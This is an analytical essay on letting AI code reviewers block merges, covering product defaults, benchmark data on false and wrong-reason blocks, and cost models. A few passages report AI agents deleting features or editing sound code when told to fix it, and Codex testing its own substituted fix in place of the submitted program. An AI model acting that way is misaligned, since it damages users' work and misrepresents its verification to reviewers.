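GitHub collects security alerts under a feature called code scanning. The usual source is CodeQL, GitHub's rule-based scanner. Since April 2024, when GitHub's *Code scanning now allows configuring rulesets* (2024) announced a beta version, administrators have been able to block merges on those alerts directly, without a required status check. GitHub's *Code scanning merge protection* gives three conditions that trigger the block:

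- A required tool reports an alert at a severity the team has chosen.
- The tool's analysis is still running.
- Nobody has set up the tool for the repository.

According to GitHub's *Set code scanning merge protection*, a team can block merges on critical security alerts only, on those rated high or higher, on those rated medium or higher, or on all of them. An unfinished or missing analysis also blocks the merge, so a change can't get through just because the scanner never ran.

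The rule applies to an alert only if every line the alert identifies is in the pull request's diff, so it can fail to block a change that weakens access control in code outside the diff. Suppose a developer removes the owner check from `Invoice.find`, and a scanner then reports the older endpoints that relied on that check. Those endpoints aren't in the diff, so the alerts wouldn't block the change that made them unsafe.

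The rule doesn't apply to merge queue groups, the combined commits that GitHub tests in a queue. It can keep the invoice change from joining the queue, but it can't stop an unsafe combination of two changes, as a required status check can. GitHub also exempts pull requests opened by Dependabot, its bot for updating software packages, when the standard CodeQL setup analyzes them.

Model findings don't go through this rule, even though they appear in the same place. In July 2026 GitHub added model-based security findings to pull requests, and its announcement, *Code scanning shows AI security detections on pull requests* (2026), described them as informational. The feature is now called AI Scan. Its findings don't fail the code scanning check, and teams can't yet use them in merge rules, according to GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests*.

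AI Scan covers languages that CodeQL doesn't, such as PHP. If a pull request has the same SQL injection in a Python file and a PHP file, CodeQL reports the Python one and the rule blocks the merge. AI Scan reports the PHP one in the same list, with a small "AI" label, but that finding doesn't block the merge. The developer can therefore merge after fixing only the Python file. AI Scan wouldn't examine the invoice endpoint, because it is in Python.

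A team could probably get around the restriction by having its own model reviewer write findings in SARIF, the standard file format GitHub accepts for alerts from other companies' scanners. The merge rule selects alerts by tool and severity, so it should treat these findings like any other alert. People whose merges were blocked would have no easy way to know that the block came from a model whose answer might change on the next run.

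GitHub Code Quality works in a similar way. An administrator can block merges on errors only, on warnings and higher, on notes and higher, or on all findings, and the developer clears the block by fixing each finding or dismissing it with a reason. But according to GitHub's *Setting code quality thresholds for pull requests*, model findings can't be used as a threshold. Pull requests show only CodeQL's findings anyway, because GitHub runs Code Quality's model analysis on the default branch, after the merge.

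GitLab blocks merges through approval policies, which are available in its most expensive tier. When a security scanner reports a new vulnerability at a chosen severity, the policy requires approval from specified people, such as the security team. They can approve the change without a fix, so the block mainly ensures that the right person has seen the finding. The scanners are conventional ones that look for problems such as risky code patterns, leaked passwords and vulnerable packages. GitLab's *Merge request approval policies* warns that the policies don't check whether a scan report is authentic. They would presumably accept an AI model's findings in the right format, as well as a report that somebody had edited to remove a finding.

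### Defaults in late 2026

The table shows what each product does if a team turns it on and changes nothing else. The dates show when the information was current. Sourcery's documentation and GitLab's page on approval policies are undated.

| Product | Source of the findings | Default effect on the merge | How a team can make findings block | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Code Review | Model | None; the check always ends neutral | Write a script that reads the severity counts | August 2026 |
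| GitHub: Copilot code review | Model | None; Copilot leaves a "Comment" review | Require resolved conversations | September 2026 |
| GitHub: AI Scan | Model | None | Merge rules can't use these findings | November 2026 |
| GitHub: Code Quality | Rules, on pull requests | None | Add a branch rule with a severity level | August 2026 |
| CodeRabbit | Model | None; its findings are comments | Turn on Automatic Approvals | November 2026 |
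| Sourcery | Model | None, although a security finding fails the check | Require the check | Undated |
| GitLab: Duo code review | Model | None; its findings are comments | Turn on the beta setting for change requests | November 2026 |
| GitLab: approval policies | Mostly rule-based scanners | A new policy blocks until somebody approves | Create a policy | Undated |
| Sentry: Code Review | Model | None; findings make the check neutral | Findings never fail the check, and Sentry advises against requiring it | Until December 8, 2026 |

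"None" applies only if the repository doesn't require conversations to be resolved before merging. If it does, comments from Copilot, CodeRabbit or Duo can block a merge on the first day, even if nobody intended it.

None of the model reviewers in the table blocks a merge by default. The one product that does is GitLab's approval policy, which mostly handles conventional scanners and blocks only after an administrator creates it. GitLab's security team runs a separate model reviewer on GitLab's main repository. GitLab's *Automated MR Security Reviewer* tells staff not to merge or block a change based on that reviewer's output alone while the team evaluates whether its findings are reliable.

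Several of these defaults changed during 2026. On September 1, GitHub gave administrators the option to let Copilot approve pull requests, which is off by default (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). Earlier, when Code Quality became generally available on July 20, enabling it also made Copilot review every pull request to the default branch. Customers objected that adding a reviewer should be their choice, and on August 7 GitHub (2026) turned those automatic reviews off, including in repositories that already had them, unless the team had edited the rule that triggered them. A team that relied on the reviews would have stopped getting them, but its pull requests would still have merged because the reviews had never been required.

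## How reliable a model's verdict is as a merge decision

When a model review can block a merge, the repository acts only on whether the review passes or fails. The model can wrongly block a sound change or pass an unsafe one. It can also be right by luck, if it blocks an unsafe change over an unrelated problem, and its verdict can change when the same review runs again. Research from 2026 covers missed vulnerabilities and wrong explanations fairly well, but has much less on how often a model would block ordinary, sound pull requests.

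### Blocks for the wrong reason

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues published a benchmark that scores a verdict separately from the reason given for it. It has 89 pull requests with a known vulnerability, which the researchers call malicious, and 50 benign controls. They made 44 of the vulnerable ones by omitting or reversing parts of real security fixes. Another 33 come from project histories where an earlier fix was incomplete, and the researchers' own tool, PRGuard, found the other 12. They used 14 of the 89 to develop PRGuard and excluded those from the results.

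Each review of a vulnerable pull request gets three scores:

- **Verdict:** did the reviewer block the change?
- **Identification:** did it describe the actual vulnerability, including what is missing and what an attacker gains?
- **Evidence:** did it also support that description with correct facts and locations in the code?

A review that blocked the invoice endpoint change and gave only "authorization issue" as the reason would score only for the verdict. To score for identification, it would have to explain that any logged-in customer can read any invoice because nothing checks who owns it. It could earn the evidence score by citing the unguarded lookup and the older receipt endpoint, which does check ownership. A block that earns all three scores is attributable.

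The researchers compared PRGuard with CodeRabbit on 31 vulnerable pull requests. PRGuard first uses an ordinary program to gather related code from the repository. A model then proposes possible vulnerabilities, and a separate model call tests each one against the code. PRGuard blocks the change if at least one vulnerability is confirmed, comments if one is plausible but unproven, and otherwise approves. The researchers counted any Critical or Major security finding from CodeRabbit as a block.

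| | CodeRabbit | PRGuard, using DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| **All 31 cases** | | |
| Blocked | 24 | 22 |
| Named the real vulnerability | 16 | 22 |
| Attributable blocks | 16 | 19 |
| **The 14 cases of a missing safeguard** | | |
| Blocked | 9 | 9 |
| Named the real vulnerability | 3 | 9 |

CodeRabbit does slightly better on verdicts alone, but 8 of its 24 blocks were for something other than the vulnerability that made the change unsafe. Of PRGuard's 22 blocks, 3 lacked the right reason or enough evidence for it.

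One of the missing safeguards closely resembles the invoice flaw. A pull request to an automation platform let users resume a paused AI agent by sending the identifier of its run. The new code checked that the user belonged to the project named in the web address, but an older lookup function returned any run with a matching identifier, even if it belonged to another project. Someone with the identifier could therefore resume another project's agent, read its saved conversation, and approve or reject its next action. CodeRabbit blocked the pull request for a different problem, the way the page displayed secrets in the browser.

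As with the rate limit added to the invoice endpoint, a developer could clear the block by fixing the reported problem and leave the lookup unchanged. The pull request would then show that a security check found a problem and the author fixed it, which might make a colleague less likely to look for another. The block might have helped if it had prompted somebody to read the code carefully, but it gave them no reason to read the lookup.

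CodeRabbit named the vulnerability in 16 of the 24 cases where the changed files contained the necessary evidence, and in none of the 7 where the evidence was elsewhere. Access to the rest of the repository doesn't solve this by itself. In a small additional test, the researchers let OpenAI's Codex agent search the whole repository in three cases where the key evidence was a similar piece of code with no direct link to the change. The agent blocked the change in four of six runs but never named the vulnerability.

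The comparison between the two tools is weaker than the headline numbers suggest, because PRGuard had found 12 of the 31 vulnerabilities in the first place. It used GPT-5.5 to find them and DeepSeek in the comparison, but most of the method was the same. Subtracting those 12 cases from the totals gives a different picture:

| | 19 cases from project histories | 12 cases PRGuard had found |
|---|---|---|
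| CodeRabbit: blocked | 14 | 10 |
| CodeRabbit: named the vulnerability | 12 | 4 |
| CodeRabbit: attributable blocks | 12 | 4 |
| PRGuard: blocked | 12 | 10 |
| PRGuard: named the vulnerability | 12 | 10 |
| PRGuard: attributable blocks | 9 | 10 |

On the 19 cases from project histories, the tools named the same number of vulnerabilities, and CodeRabbit had more attributable blocks. PRGuard's entire advantage comes from the cases it had helped select. The frequency of wrong-reason blocks also depends heavily on the sample. For CodeRabbit, it was 2 of 14 blocks in one group and 6 of 10 in the other, probably partly because 9 of the 12 vulnerabilities PRGuard found were missing safeguards, compared with 5 of the other 19.

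A larger benchmark suggests that wrong explanations are common. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 real changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into Firefox, OpenSSL and seven other projects written in C, C++ or Rust. The models each found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the vulnerabilities. In 68% of the misses, the model flagged a file that contained the vulnerability but described the wrong problem.

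In one of these cases, a nine-line change to curl, a program for transferring data, left the code pointing to memory that had already been released. All eight models flagged something in the right file, but four described the bug as a failure to release the memory. A developer who relied on those four would have looked for a place to release it, when the program was already releasing it too early.

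Claude Opus 5.5, one of the eight models tested, also judged whether each explanation was correct. A second model agreed with 96.9% of its judgments on reviews that reported something, so using it as the judge probably didn't distort the results much. The models produced lists of findings instead of merge verdicts, so the study doesn't show how many of the wrong explanations would have blocked a merge. It also covers only accidental flaws, and an author can make detection harder by wording a pull request to mislead the reviewer.

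### False blocks on sound changes

Each of the 50 controls in Chen and colleagues' benchmark contains a complete security fix, so the researchers counted any block as a false positive. PRGuard blocked 5 of them (10%) with GPT-5.5 and 4 (8%) with DeepSeek. With so few controls, 4 in 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 19%.

CodeRabbit reviewed only six of the controls and blocked none. This is weak evidence that it rarely blocks sound changes, because a tool that wrongly blocked a quarter of them would still pass all six about 18% of the time.

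The controls also differ from most pull requests because they are all security fixes. A typical change, such as one to a page layout or a tax rate, may give a security reviewer little to object to, so the false-block rate on everyday work could be lower. It could also be higher, because everyday pull requests can be larger and harder to follow, and the researchers excluded very large changes when selecting 44 of the 50 controls. The researchers knew that each control fixed one vulnerability but not whether the repository contained others, so some of the false blocks may have been correct.

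There is much more data on short programs. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) tested six models from six vendors on 424 programs labelled correct and 612 labelled buggy. Each program was a Python or Java function with a written requirement, and the models had to decide whether the function met it. One prompt asked for only a verdict, and another also asked for an explanation and a fix.

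| | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs rejected, before label correction | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Correct programs rejected, after label correction | 3.7% | 5.9% |
| Buggy programs accepted | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The large drop in the second row came from mistakes in the benchmark. Farrag investigated the rejected programs and found that many had real defects that the benchmark's tests had missed, such as numbers too large for the program to handle. In all, 79 programs that had passed an initial audit of the labels were defective. Farrag concentrated on programs that a model had rejected, so some defective programs that every model accepted probably still count as correct, and the corrected rates may be slightly too low. A team that counts every finding its developers reject as a false alarm could likewise mislabel real defects.

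Even the uncorrected rates are far below those in the study that Farrag replicated, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026). Jin and Chen's five models rejected an average of 41.9% of supposedly correct programs when asked only for a verdict, and 60.7% when also asked to explain it and fix the code. Scored the same way, Farrag's models rejected 14.9% and 20.3%. Newer models are a likely reason for the difference, but the settings and system prompts also changed.

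The choice of model matters more than the choice of prompt. Before label correction, the bare-verdict rate ranged from 1.9% for GLM 5.3 Flash to 24.8% for GPT-6 Luna. With the longer prompt, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6% of correct programs, while the larger Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8%. A false-block rate measured with one model is therefore a poor predictor of the rate for a check that uses another, even one from the same company.

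Asking a blocking check for only a verdict produces fewer false rejections, but the developer then has to work out why her change failed. When the models correctly rejected a program under the longer prompt, the explanation identified the actual defect in 99.5% of reviews, as judged by two other models. About 93% of the suggested fixes passed the tests.

Those results are too good to expect on pull requests. The reviewer of a short function is told what it should do and can see all the relevant code. The invoice endpoint has no statement of who may read an invoice, and the best evidence is in two other files. Farrag's study also isn't about security. One of its programs calculates the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which has the same right answer in every application.

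In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested review agents on a harder task, finding bugs in 1,000 pull requests from open-source projects. Each pull request had a bug that people had later confirmed. The best agent described 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments, whereas Farrag's models caught about 99% of buggy programs. Performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 pull requests from two large proprietary repositories, partly because fewer of those bugs were visible in the diff. The study can't provide a false-block rate because every pull request in it contained a known bug.

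A developer who acts on a false block may also damage working code. For programs that still counted as correct after Farrag's label review, 28.9% of the models' suggested fixes failed the tests or didn't run. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) reports similar behavior from coding agents told to review and fix five pull requests that needed no fixes. Claude Haiku 4.5 edited the code unnecessarily in 64% of its runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 80% and deleted the new feature in the other 20%. Telling an agent to fix something encourages edits, and five pull requests is a tiny sample. But when the same agents received reports from a separate checker that found nothing to correct, they left the code unchanged in all 75 runs.

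Several other figures from 2026 look like false-block rates but measure something else:

- **Wrong comments.** *CIVER* (2026) tests a method for checking a reviewer's comments before anyone sees them. It cut false-positive comments from 2.14 to 1.65 per pull request, out of about six comments in total. If every comment could block, most pull requests would probably fail, but few teams would set up a check that way.
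- **False accusations of malice.** Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues, in *From single pull requests to full software packages*, describe a tool that Datadog, a monitoring company, uses to find deliberately malicious code. On 690 test changes, a cheap first model raised 17 false alarms, and a second model that investigated them eliminated all 17. The tool looks for things like hidden downloads, so it isn't designed to catch a forgotten owner check.
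- **Emergency overrides.** At Cloudflare, where a serious finding does block a merge, engineers used the emergency override on 0.6% of pull requests in one month. Some of those overrides may have been for urgent fixes instead of false findings, and an engineer can also deal with a false finding by arguing with the reviewer or changing the code.
- **False alarms from a scanner.** Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, examined 433 alarms from the rule-based scanner that Tencent uses in code review. People had judged 328 of them false, or 76%. That is a share of alarms, not of sound changes, so it isn't comparable with PRGuard's 8% to 10%. It does show that rule-based checks can also be wrong most of the time they raise an alarm.

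None of these studies measured false blocks directly, which would require running a reviewer on a large sample of everyday pull requests and having people investigate every block. PRGuard's 8% to 10% is the closest figure, and it comes from one research tool and 50 security fixes. Even with a precise rate, a team couldn't determine what share of its blocks are wrong, because that also depends on how rare real flaws are.

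### Different verdicts on the same code

Chen and colleagues ran PRGuard twice on 44 of the vulnerable pull requests. The verdict changed between block and no block in 8 cases (18.2%) with GPT-5.5 and in 11 (25%) with DeepSeek. Because all 44 contained a vulnerability, these figures show how unstable correct blocks are, but not whether false blocks are equally unstable.

PRGuard's findings changed much less between runs than its verdicts. Whether the review named the real vulnerability changed in only 2 cases with GPT-5.5 and 3 with DeepSeek. But when the model found the same flaw twice, it sometimes rated the evidence strong enough to block on only one run. An advisory comment could have told the author about the flaw both times, while under the blocking rule a small difference in that rating changed the merge decision.

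Other models vary even more. *VeeReview* (2026) uses a model for a non-security task, scoring how well pull requests match development work with verification. It scored 19 pull requests three times each, and the complete verdict was the same every time for only 33% of them. On Farrag's short programs, by contrast, the verdict changed in 2.6% of the 3,341 requests that the models happened to answer twice.

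Repeated review gives a sound change several chances to fail. At Cloudflare, the average pull request gets 2.7 reviews. Suppose that a model wrongly blocks 8% of sound changes, roughly PRGuard's rate with DeepSeek, and that each run is independent of the others. The chance of at least one false block is then:

1 − (1 − 0.08)^2.7 ≈ 0.20, or about 20%

| Number of reviews | Chance of at least one false block |
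|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 15% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 5 | 34% |
| 10 | 57% |

Of 1,000 sound pull requests, the model would block about 80 at the first review and about 200 at some point before they merged. A team that measured only the first review would underestimate how often the check interrupts its developers.

Rerunning the check also makes it easier for an unsafe change to get through. If a model blocks a vulnerable pull request in 80% of independent runs, a developer who runs the check up to three times has a 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, chance of getting a pass.

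Real runs aren't independent, however, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. In Farrag's data, models gave a second review after 167 rejections of programs labelled correct. They reversed only 28 of those rejections, repeating 83%. Independent runs would have repeated only about 10% to 16%. Some of the repeated rejections were presumably right, since the data predates the final label correction.

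If false blocks on pull requests were equally persistent, the chance of at least one in two reviews would be about 9.3%, not 15%. The first review would wrongly block 8% of pull requests, and the second would wrongly block about 1.3% that had passed the first. A third review would add at most another 1.3%. These figures assume that the code stays the same between reviews, but reviews are repeated mainly because the code has changed. Each push can add code that the model wrongly flags, which moves the real figure back toward 20%.

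The result of each run also depends on how the reviewer handles its earlier findings. Cloudflare's reviewer has to repeat unfixed findings, so a false one usually persists if the author does nothing. If she replies "won't fix", the reviewer treats the finding as resolved. If she replies that she disagrees, it reads her reasons and either drops the finding or defends it. A false block can therefore last through several reviews and then disappear permanently once someone explains the mistake.

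Running several reviews and blocking only when they agree removes some of the noise, but not all of it. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), researchers used a language model to scan the same version of Pillow, an image-processing library, ten times. Findings supported by several separate judgments within one scan appeared in all ten scans 73.0% of the time, compared with 15.8% for findings supported by only one judgment.

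A finding can appear every time and still be false. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a supposed flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that more than 80 model agents unanimously endorsed, including agents assigned to argue against it. A single practical test showed that the flaw didn't exist.

Letting the reviewer run code doesn't guarantee it will run such a test. Farrag gave OpenAI's Codex agent permission to run the short programs it was reviewing, and it still rejected 26 of 143 programs labelled correct. Codex ran commands in 171 of 300 reviews. In 168 of those, it first replaced the submitted program with its own fix and tested only the fix, so the result couldn't show whether the original was wrong.

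## The cost of a false block and the reasons most checks stay advisory

A check that wrongly blocks only 8% of sound changes could still be wrong in most of its blocks, because sound changes greatly outnumber vulnerable ones. Whether the check is worth having then depends on how much harm each false block causes and how much the correct ones prevent.

### How many blocks are right

The share of blocks that are right depends on three rates:

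- the base rate *b*, the share of pull requests that contain a vulnerability
- the detection rate *r*, the share of those that the check blocks
- the false-block rate *f*, the share of sound pull requests that it blocks

Share of blocks that are right = *b* × *r* / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Suppose a team opens 1,000 pull requests and 10 of them contain a vulnerability, an assumed rate of 1%. Suppose also that the check catches 78% of those 10, about the share that the best model found in the benchmark of Firefox, OpenSSL and similar projects. This is generous, since not every finding would have led to a block. The check would then correctly block about 8 pull requests, and any block among the other 990 would be wrong.

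| False-block rate | Right blocks | Wrong blocks | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 8 | 79 | 9% |
| 1% | 8 | 10 | 44% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 1 | 89% |

The 8% comes from PRGuard's test on 50 security fixes, and the two lower rates are hypothetical. Better detection would hardly help in the first row, because a check that caught all 10 vulnerabilities would still make 79 wrong blocks, and only 11% of its blocks would be right.

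A check's usefulness depends heavily on the base rate of vulnerable pull requests. If only one in 1,000 is vulnerable, a check with an 8% false-block rate wrongly blocks about 80 of those 1,000 and catches at most one flaw. If 5% are vulnerable, it correctly blocks 39 and wrongly blocks 76. The same product could therefore seem useful to a team that writes new billing endpoints every day and useless to a team that mostly edits help pages.

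### When a block is worth more than a comment

In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues published the formula behind OpenAI's code reviewer. The reviewer should post a comment only if this is positive:

P(correct) × *C*(saved) − *C*(human verification) − P(incorrect) × *C*(false alarm)

The first term is the chance that the finding is right, multiplied by the cost it would save. The second is the cost of checking the finding, which applies whether it is right or wrong. The third is the chance that the finding is wrong, multiplied by the further damage a false alarm does.

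As an invented example, suppose a correct finding saves an hour, checking any finding takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 5. A finding with a 50% chance of being right is worth 30 − 10 − 2.5 = 17.5 minutes. At 20%, it is worth 12 − 10 − 4 = −2 minutes, so the reviewer should not post it. Even a correct comment can have negative value. OpenAI gives the example of a typo in a personal research notebook.

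Checking can take much longer than 10 minutes. Trębacz said in a talk about the reviewer that several comments on her own code had seemed wrong until an hour of investigation showed that the model was right. OpenAI chose to miss somewhat more bugs to get fewer false alarms, reasoning that developers will bypass a noisy system.

The formula doesn't cover blocking, but the same reasoning extends to it. The extra benefit of a block comes from correct findings that the author would have ignored, and the extra cost comes from wrong ones. A block therefore beats a comment when:

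*p* × *d* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the finding is right, *d* is the added chance that somebody fixes the flaw because the check blocks, *L* is the loss that the fix avoids, and *C* is the cost of a false block. Solving for *p* gives the break-even point:

*p* = *C* / (*C* + *d* × *L*)

Suppose a false block costs $200 in people's time, and a flaw like the one in the invoice endpoint costs $20,000 on average if it reaches customers, including cases where nobody exploits it. Suppose also that authors fix 50% of such flaws after a comment and 90% after a block, so *d* is 0.4. The break-even point is then 200 / (200 + 0.4 × 20,000), or about 2.4%. The table varies these invented numbers but keeps the cost of a false block at $200.

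| Loss avoided (*L*) | Added chance of a fix (*d*) | Break-even chance that the finding is right (*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.4 | 50% |
| $20,000 | 0.4 | 2.4% |
| $200,000 | 0.4 | 0.25% |
| $20,000 | 0.1 | 9.1% |

When the possible loss is large, a blocking check can be worthwhile even if about nine in ten of its blocks are wrong. The check that makes 8 right blocks and 79 wrong ones is an example. At a loss of $20,000 per flaw and a *d* of 0.4, blocking prevents about $62,400 of losses and costs about $15,800, so the team saves about $46,600 overall.

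That result assumes developers keep taking the blocks seriously. After enough false blocks, they may start overriding them without reading the findings, and then a block gets few more flaws fixed than a comment would. If *d* falls to 0.1 and the model's accuracy stays the same, the check prevents about $15,600 of losses but still costs $15,800.

The loss is the hardest number to estimate, and anyone who wants a block can justify one by imagining a large enough breach. The estimate should be the expected loss from merging this particular flaw, allowing for the chance that a later test or an outside researcher finds it first. The chance that the finding is right should also include whether its stated reason is right, since a block for the wrong reason can leave the expensive flaw in place.

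### What Google and Facebook learned from older scanners

Between 2006 and 2011, long before model reviews existed, Google tried three times to get its engineers to use FindBugs, a rule-based scanner for Java. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, a 2018 article, reports that few engineers visited the first attempt, a dashboard of bugs. Then, during a company-wide effort in May 2009, engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings and filed bug reports for 44% of them, but fixed only 16%. The third attempt posted warnings during code review, but false positives made developers lose confidence in it.

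Google's later platform, Tricorder, had explicit limits on false positives. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) defines an "effective false positive" as any report that a developer chooses not to act on, even if it is technically correct. Fewer than 10% of the reports shown in code review could be effective false positives. For checks that break the build, the limit was "essentially zero".

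According to the 2018 article, one of its writers chose the 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily", though it seemed to work well for developers. Google enforced the limit with a "Not useful" button beside each report. If an analyzer's ratio of "Not useful" clicks to "Please fix" clicks went above 10%, the Tricorder team disabled the analyzer until its owners improved it. Some teams asked for analyzers that could block a merge. These were usually very specific checks with no false positives, such as checks that a team's own library was used correctly.

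Google's limit applies to the share of reports that are wrong, so it is much stricter than a 10% false-block rate. In the example with 79 wrong blocks, 91% of the findings are wrong, about nine times the share Google allowed for comments. With the same base rate and detection rate, a check would meet the limit only if it wrongly flagged less than about 0.09% of sound changes.

However, Google set these limits for bugs of every kind, including minor ones, and the break-even formula suggests tolerating more false positives from security checks. Facebook's engineers accepted more false positives from a tool when the bugs it looked for threatened security or privacy, according to *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, a 2019 article about two scanners they had built.

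The same article shows that comments can lead developers to fix most reported issues without blocking a merge. Facebook first ran a scanner called Infer once a night and assigned 20 to 30 of its reports to developers, who fixed almost none of them. The team then had Infer comment on changes during code review, and developers fixed over 70% of the issues it reported. The analysis and its false-positive rate were the same, but the reports now concerned code the developers were already thinking about.

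After that switch, blocking merges could have affected at most the remaining 30% of reports, some of which were false alarms. A team that moves its reports from a dashboard to the pull request may therefore get most of the benefit before it blocks anything.

Facebook blocked some changes over findings from its security scanner, Zoncolan, but usually only after a person had reviewed the finding. The scanner sent new findings to the security engineer on call, who confirmed the problem, blocked the change, and helped the author fix it. For the most reliable categories, Zoncolan commented on the change directly. Having an engineer review findings first spares authors most false blocks, but someone has to read them. With the 8% check, the engineer would read 87 findings for every 1,000 pull requests and send 8 to authors. Zoncolan was far more accurate than the 8% check, with people acting on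 close to 80% of its findings.

### How many teams block

Nobody seems to have counted how many teams let a model's review block a merge. The claim that most teams don't allow this rests on product defaults and individual companies' published accounts.

The largest recent survey, reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), covered 2,590 developers at one large software company in July and August 2026. Of these, 93% had seen an AI review bot comment on pull requests they were reviewing, and 82% had themselves used AI to review code. The survey's closest question to blocking was about pull requests that are too large or complex. Only 18% had used or seen a rule that blocks those, though a program can apply such a rule without any risk of hallucination.

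Repository studies leave the same gap. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) examined 16 AI review tools that run in GitHub Actions and the 178 established repositories that had set them up. It sorted the tools' optional settings into nine groups, such as which model to use and which files to ignore, and none of the groups concerns blocking a merge. *LLMs in DevSecOps* (Chitraju and Pritom, 2026) found 21 studies of language models in software security that met its criteria. Only three were about review, and those relied mainly on open-source projects or other tests outside production.

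There is better data on conventional scanners. In *How Developers Engage with Static Analysis Tools in Different Contexts*, Vassallo, Panichella and colleagues (2020) read the contribution guidelines and configuration files of 176 popular open-source projects. They found that 66% specified how contributors should use such tools, but only 37% enforced their use on new contributions. AI checks are newer and less consistent, so the share of projects that enforce them is probably no larger, though this is only a guess.

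Published policies mostly keep AI security checks advisory. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Copilot Code Reviews* describes Copilot's comments as advisory and no replacement for a security review. GitLab tells its staff not to block a merge on its security reviewer's output alone, but Cloudflare does block on serious findings. Organizations that write about their reviews may not be typical, so even a dozen such accounts wouldn't establish what percentage of checks are advisory.

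### The reasons teams give, and how good they are

False blocks are the best reason to keep a check advisory, and developers see many bad comments. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 35% said AI review comments were inaccurate at least half the time. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed developers' replies to 31,073 CodeRabbit comments in 239 open-source repositories. Developers rejected 56.3% of the comments and accepted 36.4%, and most of the rest led to discussion.

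But those replies aren't a fair sample. CodeRabbit left 332,693 comments in these repositories, and the researchers excluded the 91% that got no answer. Developers who disagree with a comment have more reason to reply than those who agree, who may simply fix the code. The comments also cover every kind of problem, not only security, and the data ends in September 2025.

A reviewer with a narrower job can do better. *iCodeReviewer* (Peng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a security reviewer at Huawei that uses an ordinary program to identify what the code does, then uses a model to check only for flaws that such code could have. For example, it doesn't check for memory leaks if the code never allocates memory. Developers accepted up to 84% of its comments in production. But its list of flaws consists mainly of memory errors, arithmetic mistakes and injections, so it wouldn't look for the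 missing owner check in the invoice endpoint. A low false-block rate is probably hardest to achieve for the flaws that most justify using a model.

Delay is a weaker reason to keep a check advisory, because the review takes just as long to run either way. Blocking adds a wait only if the review finishes after everything else or reports something the author has to deal with. The review should rarely finish last where changes wait hours for a human review anyway, as they often do at Cloudflare.

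The evidence on whether model reviews slow teams down is mixed. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) compared how quickly pull requests on GitHub merged. At any given moment, an open pull request written by a person was about 4% more likely to merge if Copilot had reviewed it, while one written by a bot was 21.5% less likely. These are correlations, and the changes that teams ask Copilot to review may differ from the rest. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (Ramesh, Bose and colleagues, 2025) cites an industry study in which model reviews made pull requests take longer to close because some suggestions were redundant or wrong. Part of the delay therefore comes from false findings, and a team that adds up the two separately would count that part twice.

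When a check is required, one failure at a vendor can stop every merge in the company. That risk is a reason to decide, before turning on the block, whether changes may merge without a review during an outage. Because a team can plan for outages this way, they are a weak reason never to block.

If a model blocks an urgent release over a flaw that doesn't exist, it may be unclear whether the vendor, the security team or the person who switched on the check is responsible. But responsibility can be just as unclear without a blocking model. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a fintech startup whose rules required one approval from another account and one passing test job. In one case, the lead account merged a 922-line change, written at least partly by a coding agent, 42 seconds after the approval and the test. The platform recorded which accounts had acted, but not who had decided to approve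 or merge.

The startup also tested its row-level security, the database rules that determine which records each user may read. That test might catch a flaw like the one in the invoice endpoint, but it ran only after the merge. Keeping it out of the merge rules didn't make anyone more accountable for a leak. Facebook's practice of having a security engineer confirm an alarm seems better, because a named person is then responsible for the block.

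Vendors may also make checks advisory by default because they don't want customers to blame them for stopped releases. A customer notices a false block within minutes and can easily see what caused it. A flaw that a customer merged after ignoring a comment may come to light a year later, if ever, and the vendor can point to the comment. This motive is plausible but hard to document, because few companies would advertise it. A more respectable explanation is that vendors don't know what a flaw or a false block would cost each customer, so they can't calculate each customer's break-even point.

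### What happens to advice

OpenAI's AI reviewer examines every internal pull request, and by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 external ones a day. According to Trębacz and colleagues, developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, and over 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive.

The 52.7% could understate or overstate the reviewer's precision, the share of its comments that are correct. It could understate precision because an author may agree with a comment but postpone the fix, or wrongly dismiss the comment, as Trębacz nearly did. It could overstate precision because people sometimes act on bad advice. One developer whom Newman and colleagues interviewed described AI comments that made no sense but sounded reasonable, so coworkers changed their code and introduced problems.

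Even a true precision figure wouldn't give the false-block rate, which depends on how many sound pull requests receive a comment. OpenAI reports that its reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by its coding agent, Codex. If every comment blocked a merge, the reviewer would stop more than a third of these pull requests, many over problems unrelated to security.

The main argument against advisory checks is that they protect nobody when developers ignore them. In the survey, 45% of developers said that authors failed to engage with AI comments at least half the time. Developers at Google also ignored compiler warnings, so the compiler team fixed every existing case of a problem and then turned the warning into an error that broke the build.

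Sometimes no person may read the advice. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by coding agents. About 61% had no recorded review, and only other agents had reviewed a further 22.6%. People visibly took part in about 16%. If an agent wrote the invoice endpoint in a repository like these, a model could post a correct warning beside the fourth line without any person seeing it.

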